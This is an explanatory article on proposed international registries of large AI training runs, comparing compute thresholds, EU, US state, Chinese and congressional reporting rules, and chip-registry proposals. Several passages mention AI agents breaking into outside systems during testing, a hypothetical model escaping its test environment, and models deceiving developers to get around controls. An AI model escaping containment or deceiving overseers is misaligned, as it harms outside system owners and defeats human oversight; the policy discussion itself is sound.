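# International registries of large AI training runs

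## What is a registry of AI training runs, and what is it meant to do?

An international registry of AI training runs would be a shared record in which companies or governments declare the largest computations used to build AI models. Each entry would cover one training run, a continuous or linked computation that sets or changes a model's parameters. Parameters are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Only runs above an agreed size, the reporting threshold, would have to appear. Ideally the developer or its government would declare a run before it begins, which people in the field call advance notice. Nobody operates such a registry today, though most of its parts exist separately, in national reporting laws, draft treaties and the declarations that states exchange under arms-control agreements.

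### What goes into a training run

Developers build a large language model in stages. Pre-training comes first and uses the most data. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to improve the predictions. Post-training is any later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring process grades them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions, and it does not change the parameters. Reinforcement learning somewhat blurs the line between training and inference, because the model generates many answers during training.

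The size of a training run is measured by its compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that AI chips use. For ordinary language models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the rule of thumb that compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) processed in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

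*EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pre-training a fairly small open model took roughly 235,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's A100, while post-training took about 4,000. The whole project used 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The chips averaged only 21% of their peak speed during pre-training, which is one reason a run's size can't be calculated from the number of chips alone.

A frontier run, one among the largest yet trained, is an industrial project. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a common threshold in American reporting rules, would take about 1,750 times the EngGPT2 total. At the speed those A100s sustained, 100,000 of them would need around 177 days. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 400 watts, so together they could draw 40 megawatts, not counting cooling. Newer chips are several times faster, but developers also use more chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) put frontier development near hundreds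 of thousands of chips as of early 2025.

A registry of training runs is conceivable because large runs need a site, a power supply and months of planning, and few laboratories can carry them out. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) judged that only a handful of laboratories could develop frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that frontier training costs are still rising, but that early experiments with training spread over many sites may widen access.

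### Five instruments that people confuse

Proposals for AI oversight use "registry" to mean several different things, and public discussion often confuses them all with licensing. Suppose, for example, that a company called Larkfield plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, on 60,000 rented chips that each sustain about 400 trillion operations a second, for 14 weeks from 1 March 2027. Pre-training ends in early June. Post-training and testing take up the summer, and during a test in July the model escapes its test environment and gets into another company's server. Larkfield releases the finished model in September.

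| Instrument | What it would hold about Larkfield | When |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of runs | A planned run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, with its start date, expected length, chips and chip supplier | February, with a correction once the run ends |
| Model registry | The finished model: its size, training data, test results and known capabilities | September, shortly before release |
| Compute registry | The data centre's owner, location and capacity | When the data centre opens, whoever rents it later |
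| Incident register | A model under test entered an outside server | July, after the event |
| Licensing regime | An authority's decision on whether Larkfield may go ahead | Before 1 March; if the authority refuses, there is no run |

Writers most often confuse a registry of runs with a model registry, which McKernon and colleagues define as a central database of frontier models, to which developers report before public deployment. China's filing duties also focus on release. As the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, they depend mainly on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public, although regulators can then look back at how the company trained the model. Either arrangement could miss a model that its developer keeps in-house. That gap matters more than it used to. Biometric Update's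 *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reviews this year's cases in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems, and reports that all of them happened during testing, before the agents reached customers. Governments could have learned from a registry of runs that such models were being developed, but not that the break-ins had happened.

A compute registry records computing capacity. The European think tank CFG has proposed a Global Compute Registry, to which anyone holding large clusters in the member states would report their location and computing power. Larkfield's 60,000 chips would look the same in such a list whether they were used in the spring to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. However, CFG also wants its registry to track how owners use the chips, which would bring it closer to a registry of runs.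 The two kinds of registry are useful together, because an inspector can use a list of clusters to see where an undeclared run could have taken place.

Incident registers currently cause the most confusion in headlines. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A training run without such an incident would not be listed, however large it was. Smaller efforts of this kind already exist, such as the AI Incident Database, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes as an early example.

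Licensing differs from all of these because it changes what a developer may do. In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) reported on 11 November that a draft US bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. Some treaty drafts combine licensing with reporting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, would have states report runs above a threshold before they start and also obtain approval for them. Even specialists sometimes group the two. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals, uses a single "regulated" class for thresholds that trigger "licensing or monitoring".

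A registry does not require licensing, but it would provide the record of who is doing what that a licensing authority can hardly work without. Developers are wary in good part because they have noticed this. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they list licensing, tiered access and mandatory off-switches among the things it could make possible. The two statements are compatible, but the list still gives companies reason for some suspicion.

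### The 2023 proposal

The idea of a registry emerged in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That spring, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the suggestion (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). On 12 July, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Carnegie Endowment president Tino Cuéllar and technology publisher Tim O'Reilly made a much more modest proposal in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023).

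Hadfield and colleagues wanted each government to set up its own registry. Developers would be legally required to describe, in confidence, the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models, but not to hand over the models themselves. Inadequate or deceptive disclosure would bring penalties, at a minimum removal from the registry. Removal would be a serious penalty because the proposal also made it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so customers would ask developers for proof of registration. Developers would not have to meet safety standards or seek permission. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted this with the draft EU AI Act of the time, which attached further obligations and would have put model details in a public database.

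They set the threshold "near and slightly above" the capabilities of GPT-4. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains that it marked the point where governments could no longer see what companies were building, not the point where models become dangerous, and that the three expected it to move. The threshold dates from the summer of 2023 and is not a current proposal for where to draw the line.

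The 2023 plan differed from an international registry of runs in two ways. It was national, and it took legal effect when models were deployed and used, although its stated aim was to learn who was training the most sophisticated models. The 2024 report by McKernon and colleagues, Hadfield among them, kept registration before deployment and mentioned a single international registry only as something nations might eventually adopt. Requiring registration at the start of training would make the 2023 plan's method of enforcement less effective, because that plan relied on customers refusing to buy unregistered models, and a developer that trains a model for its own use, or for an army, has no customers to lose.

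### What the record is for

The most basic purpose of a registry is to let governments see which training runs are under way. Hadfield calls this "legibility", a term she takes from the political scientist James Scott. States learned to govern land and people by first recording them, with official maps and legal surnames, and later did the same with cars and pesticides. She argues that what governments know about AI is largely what private companies choose to tell them. With a registry, they would also learn of runs earlier. Larkfield's government would hear of the model in February instead of September, in time to ask questions about it.

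A registry is also meant to identify which developers the rules apply to. Several laws impose duties based on the amount of compute used in training. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Regulators cannot enforce such duties without knowing which developers have crossed the threshold. McKernon and colleagues compare this to company registration, which requires a firm to name someone who can receive legal papers. Hadfield and colleagues also hoped that most honest developers would register, so that anyone who did not would merit a closer look. That works only if the authorities have another way to detect unregistered developers.

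The third purpose, giving states a common account of the facts, is the most demanding and the one that calls for an international registry. States need such an account if they want to agree on limits, or merely to stop guessing about each other. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, observes that no credible mechanisms exist to verify claims about training runs, which makes trust and treaties hard to sustain. A shared record would give states a specific statement to check or dispute, though the statement could still be false. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute rules has produced an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total is accurate or that developers have disclosed all the relevant runs.

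These purposes require different designs. A confidential national registry of the kind proposed in 2023 helps a government monitor its own industry and enforce its own laws, but it does not help a rival government that cannot see it. All three purposes also assume that the size of a run at least partly indicates what the resulting model can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts size as a proxy for danger at present but doubts that it will remain sufficient.

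### Whether one exists

As of early December 2026, public sources show no international registry of AI training runs in operation, and no agreement in force calls for one.

The United States and China have begun to build a channel for warnings about AI incidents, not a registry of training runs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the dialogue had started and that the two governments were establishing a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also mentioned exchanging practices for testing advanced models before release, but its account of his remarks includes nothing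 about notice of training runs. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other.

The wider diplomacy is at an earlier stage. Twenty-two leaders asked UN members on 21 September to consider a new institution, which could write common standards, make it possible to check compliance and convene governments when an AI system's capabilities pass a set threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. In August 2025 the General Assembly established two bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to assess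 evidence and build agreement, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. Guterres asked states at a summit in Barbados in November to begin discussing a framework with baseline transparency requirements, as UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* reports. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is in May 2027.

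In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek text of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on slowing the AI race, Trager (2026) sees little hope at present that Washington and Beijing will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He instead proposes an international standards body modeled on the boards that oversee global finance.

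## What must developers already report to governments?

As of early December 2026, the European Union appears to have the only law in force that requires developers to notify a government of a large training run itself, and the notice can be due before the run begins. California and New York use the size of a run to decide which companies their laws cover, then ask those companies for safety plans, incident reports and ownership details. China's rules depend on the service a company offers to the public. The US federal government required companies to report planned runs until January 2025.

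### The American rule that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, came closer to a registry of training runs than any measure since. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The reports had to cover the training itself, the protection of the model's parameters against theft, and the results of safety tests. Anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and capacity. The order therefore combined a registry of runs with a compute registry, both confidential.

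In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report each quarter any run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. Larkfield, the imaginary company whose run starts on 1 March 2027, would have reported by January at the latest, assuming it had settled its plans by then. Under the Defense Production Act, wilful refusal to answer carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford such a run, but prison would be a serious penalty for its executives.

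A separate Commerce Department proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models that could be useful in cyberattacks.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the quarterly reporting rule. The White House had said a year earlier that it was already using the Defense Production Act to compel reports. Those reports were confidential, so the public does not know how many runs companies declared in the fifteen months the order was in force.

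### The European Union

Developers must notify the European Commission when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* presumes systemic risk. *Article 52*, as reproduced by the European Commission, gives them two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information needed to show that the model qualifies, which in practice means a compute figure or estimate.

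The second half of that deadline can require notice before a run starts. At Larkfield's pace, a run passes 10^25 FLOP in just under five days, so the notice would be due by around 19 March at the latest. But a company that books 60,000 chips for 14 weeks already knows that the total will exceed 10^25, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 tell developers to estimate the total before a large pre-training run starts. If Larkfield settled its plans in January, its notice would be due before the run. A company that didn't settle its plans until the first day could notify two weeks in, with about a seventh of the pre-training done. The Act does not define when a plan becomes firm enough to count as knowledge.

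When notifying the Commission, a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, it continues to classify the model as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that its developer has not reported, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

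The EU rule has two weaknesses as a source of information about training runs. A notice must show that the model qualifies, but the developer does not have to give the run's start date, location or number of chips. The duty to notify also applies only to companies that put models on the EU market. A developer could train a model anywhere, keep it for internal work unconnected with any product sold in Europe, and not have to notify the Commission.

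Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's page on Article 52, which reproduces the law as amended to 27 July 2026, links to the guidelines but not to a list. This suggests, but does not prove, that the Commission had not published one. Even a complete list would name only the models and would not identify the training runs that produced them.

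The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, including notification, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) instead gives 2 August 2026 as the compliance deadline. It also cites fines of 7% of global turnover, which is the Act's highest fine for any type of violation. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone for a missing notice in the first four months of enforcement.

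### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training with the intention of using that much. The heavier duties apply to a "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. (Whether revenue is a sensible test is a question about thresholds, and comes later.)

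Larkfield would be a frontier developer under this law from 1 March, but it would not have to tell the state. If it were large, it would have to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The first to mention the new model would probably arrive in the summer, after pre-training ended. In September, at or before release, Larkfield would publish a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, along with summaries of its risk assessments. The report would not have to include the compute used or the dates of training.

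California law might not require a report of July's escape into another company's server either. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurt nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

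The filings are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office will publish yearly reports on incidents, using anonymised and aggregated details. Large frontier developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state Attorney General can seek. The penalty clause doesn't cover companies below the revenue line, so they could ignore their few duties without facing a fine under that clause. The law does protect employees responsible for addressing safety risks who report violations, which gives the state another way to learn about a company's conduct. The legislature also seems to have noticed that outsiders can't easily check who is covered, since it told the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify coverage.

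New York's RAISE Act adds a registration step. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law. It replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

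Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the running costs (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). The statement covers office addresses, contacts and owners, but not training runs (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, now or in the past five years. A first filing from an unfamiliar company would hint that it was working on something big, but the company's next run would produce no such hint.

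Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the department within 72 hours. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* says a new office inside the department will administer the law and share enforcement with the Attorney General. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill, her office listed maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related safety statutes. The bill's preemption clause targets all three laws and covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It does not mention notice of individual training runs, but the summary's grouping of the laws is weak evidence of what the Illinois law requires.

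These state laws have survived a year of pressure from the White House. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement followed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The pressure has had more effect on bills not yet passed. Utah's HB 286, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

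### China and South Korea

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes lists of the services it has accepted. Regulators can respond to violations by issuing warnings, ordering corrections or suspending the service.

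These rules apply to training only when the model is used in a public service. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, and officials can ask about the data's origin, scale and labelling and about how the algorithm works. The measures set no compute threshold and require no notice when a run starts. They also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a very large model for research without filing anything under them. Chinese officials may well learn about large runs anyway, through state funding, data-centre approvals or informal contact with companies.

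South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to manage risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The report covers this safety work and can be submitted after the training run ends.

### The bills in Congress

The federal bill that has attracted the most attention is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would create a registry of companies rather than of training runs.

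The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two financial tiers, both measured over 36 months. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would need a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security before they could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement closely resembles New York's and includes names, addresses, owners and contacts. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The penalty for operating without a statement would be $10,000 a day.

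Registration would reveal little about a run, as Larkfield's case shows. If the law had been in force for over a year and this run made Larkfield meet the tests for a large developer for the first time, Larkfield would have 90 days to register. If the 90 days started when training began, the deadline would be 30 May, about a week before pre-training ends. Unlike California's law, the bill doesn't mention compute a developer "intends to use", so a lawyer might argue that the 90 days start only when the run passes 10^26 operations, around 18 April. The deadline would then be 17 July, after pre-training ended. Later runs would not trigger a filing, and Larkfield would only have to renew its registration each year.

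The bill would also require a very large developer to hire a licensed independent verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The organisation would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months and refer any "imminent catastrophic risk" to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Developers would also have to report incidents within 72 hours. Incidents include any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is injured, so Larkfield would have to report its July escape.

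The Secretary could then suspend a model's development under a provisional order lasting 45 days or a final order lasting 90, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for defying it. But the government would have no routine way to learn that a training run had started. It would depend on verifiers, incident reports and voluntary disclosures by developers. Companies below the very large tier need no verifier, so the government might learn of a dangerous run at one of them only after something had gone wrong.

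The rival proposals do no better on this point. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would cover systems whose training cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and whose operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would receive incident reports within 15 days and could order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. It would probably not cover Larkfield's July escape and certainly not the run in March. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on 25 June that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, which they can discover only once a model exists. A Senate draft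 from Sen. Blackburn's office would register foreign AI developers and make the register public. Of the drafts already mentioned, only the Ban Superintelligence Act, with its permits, would ensure that an official knows about advanced work beforehand.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte, who co-wrote a summer AI bill, hoped the House would approve it before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

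Meanwhile, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and has published an outline but no text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. These disclosures could bring the law closer to covering training, depending on their wording.

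The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers about risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A state that wanted advance notice of training runs would probably face a dispute over whether that counted as transparency. The outline of the rewrite would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An earlier discussion draft by the same two sponsors would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June.

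Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while a Republican holds the White House. For now, federal policy consists mainly of the accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety auditors.

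### What outsiders can work out

When developers have no duty to publish the size of a run, it becomes public only if they release it or somebody estimates it. Developers of open models often release it. Meta reported that pre-training its largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the training compute, model size and hardware, citing competition and safety, and the leading closed laboratories have since normally withheld these details.

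Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of notable models, tries to fill the gap by estimating training compute. When it can, it multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Otherwise it works from reported costs or comparisons with similar models. It estimated that training took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025.

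Such figures have wide margins of error. Suppose a journalist established that Larkfield had rented 60,000 chips for 14 weeks, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The run would have used just over 10^26 FLOP if the chips averaged 20% of peak, and about 2.5 × 10^26 if they averaged 50%. The journalist would also need to know that all the chips had worked on the same model throughout. Informed observers can also be wrong. In February 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, described Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of a new generation of 10^26 FLOP models, and Anthropic then told him that it was not.

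The developers of the leading closed models released in 2026 do not appear to have published total training compute for them. It is less clear how many of those models Epoch has estimated, but an outside estimate with such a wide margin cannot show whether a company has crossed a legal threshold. The laws make little of this information public. California's transparency reports can omit compute. The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, but that summary describes data, not compute. Providers must also record the compute used in their technical documentation, which goes to regulators on request and not to the public.

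### The rules side by side

| Rule and status, early December 2026 | Trigger | What goes to whom, and when | Public part | Maximum penalty | Does the government learn that a run is under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 and proposed quarterly rule; order revoked January 2025, rule never final | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | Current and planned runs, security and test results, to the Commerce Department; quarterly under the proposal | None | $10,000 or a year in prison | Yes, up to six months ahead under the proposal |
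| EU AI Act; in force | 10^25 FLOP | Proof that the model qualifies, to the Commission, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that it will be met | List of models, if published | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually, and sometimes in advance, if the model is meant for the EU market |
| California SB 53; in force | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Internal-use risk summaries every three months and incidents within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Safety framework; report at release | $1 million per violation | No |
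| New York RAISE Act; takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties for large developers, by revenue | Owners and contacts before development or deployment, and incidents within 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services | Safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million | No, though a first filing is a hint |
| China's Interim Measures; in force | Public service able to influence opinion | Security assessment and filing, to the Cyberspace Administration | List of accepted services | Suspension of the service | No |
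| FRONTIER Act; in committee, rewrite under way | 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending tests | Owners and contacts yearly, and incidents within 72 hours, to the Commerce Department | List of companies; safety framework; audit summary; report at release | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Not routinely; a verifier or an incident might reveal it |
| AI Kill Switch Act; in committee | Over $100 million in training compute and $500 million revenue from the system | Incidents within 15 days, to Homeland Security | Not specified in published accounts | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | No |

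## What international registries have been proposed?

Most of the detailed plans for international AI oversight include a registry, but usually one of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the measures in eight such plans. Seven would record where AI chips are, five would collect reports on how owners use their computing power, and four would require an authority's approval before training starts. The comparison has no separate category for a register of training runs, but several of the plans include checks on declared runs, which someone would first have to declare. The plans differ mainly in who reports, to whom, and what the recipient can do with the information.

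### Recording chips and their uses

In *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (2024), the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that proposed the Global Compute Registry, asked the G7 governments to back an International Compute Governance Consortium. Any country could join, and the members would run it together. Owners of compute clusters would report each cluster's location and capacity to the consortium, as well as changes of ownership, especially when part of a cluster moved to a non-member state.

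This registry comes closest to recording training runs in its rules on access. An owner who let anyone else use a cluster would have to verify the customer's identity, as banks do, and report the type of use. The report could include whether the customer was training a general or a specialised model, and what risks it foresaw. Larkfield rents its 60,000 chips, so its supplier would report that Larkfield was training a general model, but would not have to report the run's size or start date. If Larkfield owned the chips and gave nobody else access, then on a literal reading it would have to report only the cluster itself. This is a serious gap, because several of the largest developers train in their own data centres. The consortium could close it by making owners report their own large jobs too.

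The record would give the consortium little power at first. The consortium would use it to write standards and publish a yearly report on the world's computing power and its likely growth. A separate impact assessment would set the thresholds above which training counts as high-risk, and would examine environmental effects and how unevenly computing power is spread across countries. CFG also describes the data as groundwork for a possible later organisation that would control access to compute, so companies would have the same reason to be suspicious as they would with the model registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed.

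CFG expects national priorities to hinder the framework. France, for example, wants to become a global AI leader and plans to invest heavily. CFG says the framework would have to respect national interests, and that the vast majority of AI models would not be subject to the standards because they don't need a large cluster. It also says China must take part, and suggests the G20, which includes China and India, as a way to reach beyond the G7. The plan is weakest on incentives, because CFG does not explain what a country would lose by staying out.

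### Making chip exports depend on oversight

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a system that countries would have a concrete reason to join, because they would need to do so to buy the best chips. The plan starts with national rules. A company would notify its own government before a frontier training run. Later it might also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually regulators could require their approval. Government AI safety institutes would share what they had learned with each other, for example that a company intends to begin training on 1 September.

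An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would sit above these national systems. It would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share in the benefits of AI. Its monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and might later extend to inspections of the largest data centres.

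Belfield explicitly proposes a register only for chips. Governments would keep notices of training runs and could share them, but he does not describe a single international register of runs. Each advanced AI chip would get a unique identity, and the companies handling it would report every transfer. He estimates that reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, member states would refuse to export large quantities of these chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield argues that countries could not avoid this restriction by stockpiling, because new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months.

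Critics of an IAEA for AI have argued that governments do not agree on the danger, that AI is unlike nuclear material because it is intangible software, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that government testing will produce evidence about the danger, that training needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, and that most assessments judge the IAEA a success. The point about equipment matters most for a registry of training runs, because it applies only to training, and the finished model is a file that someone can copy. The point about testing helps less, because tests cover existing models, and a registry is supposed to give notice of models before they exist.

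The chip agreement would encourage smuggling, and it would divide states into those that may have advanced AI and those that may not, a long-standing complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it, and China might see it as another hostile measure. Belfield answers that American export controls already create these problems, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in.

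Belfield nevertheless thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely, because of general antagonism, China's objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency would inform the allies about one another's training runs, which are the ones that worry them least. The plan also relied partly on an American reporting requirement that has lapsed since 2024, and only the EU's appears to remain.

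### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms or AI projects. It would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and judge whether each country's laws and regulators met them. Member states could refuse to import goods made using AI in uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to them. Belfield compares the organisation to the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering.

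Larkfield would deal only with its own government under this model. The international record would be a list of certified countries. If the standards included advance notice of large runs, each certified country would keep its own registry, and the international body would check that the registry existed and that someone acted on the filings. Companies would not have to trust the international body with their plans, and it could stay small.

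The system's weakness is that it relies on governments to be honest about their own territory. A government could pass excellent laws and quietly exempt a favoured company. A defence ministry's training run would fall outside a civilian scheme. Auditors could partly deal with favouritism by asking to see a sample of the filings. Belfield treats the choice between monitoring countries and monitoring projects as a spectrum.

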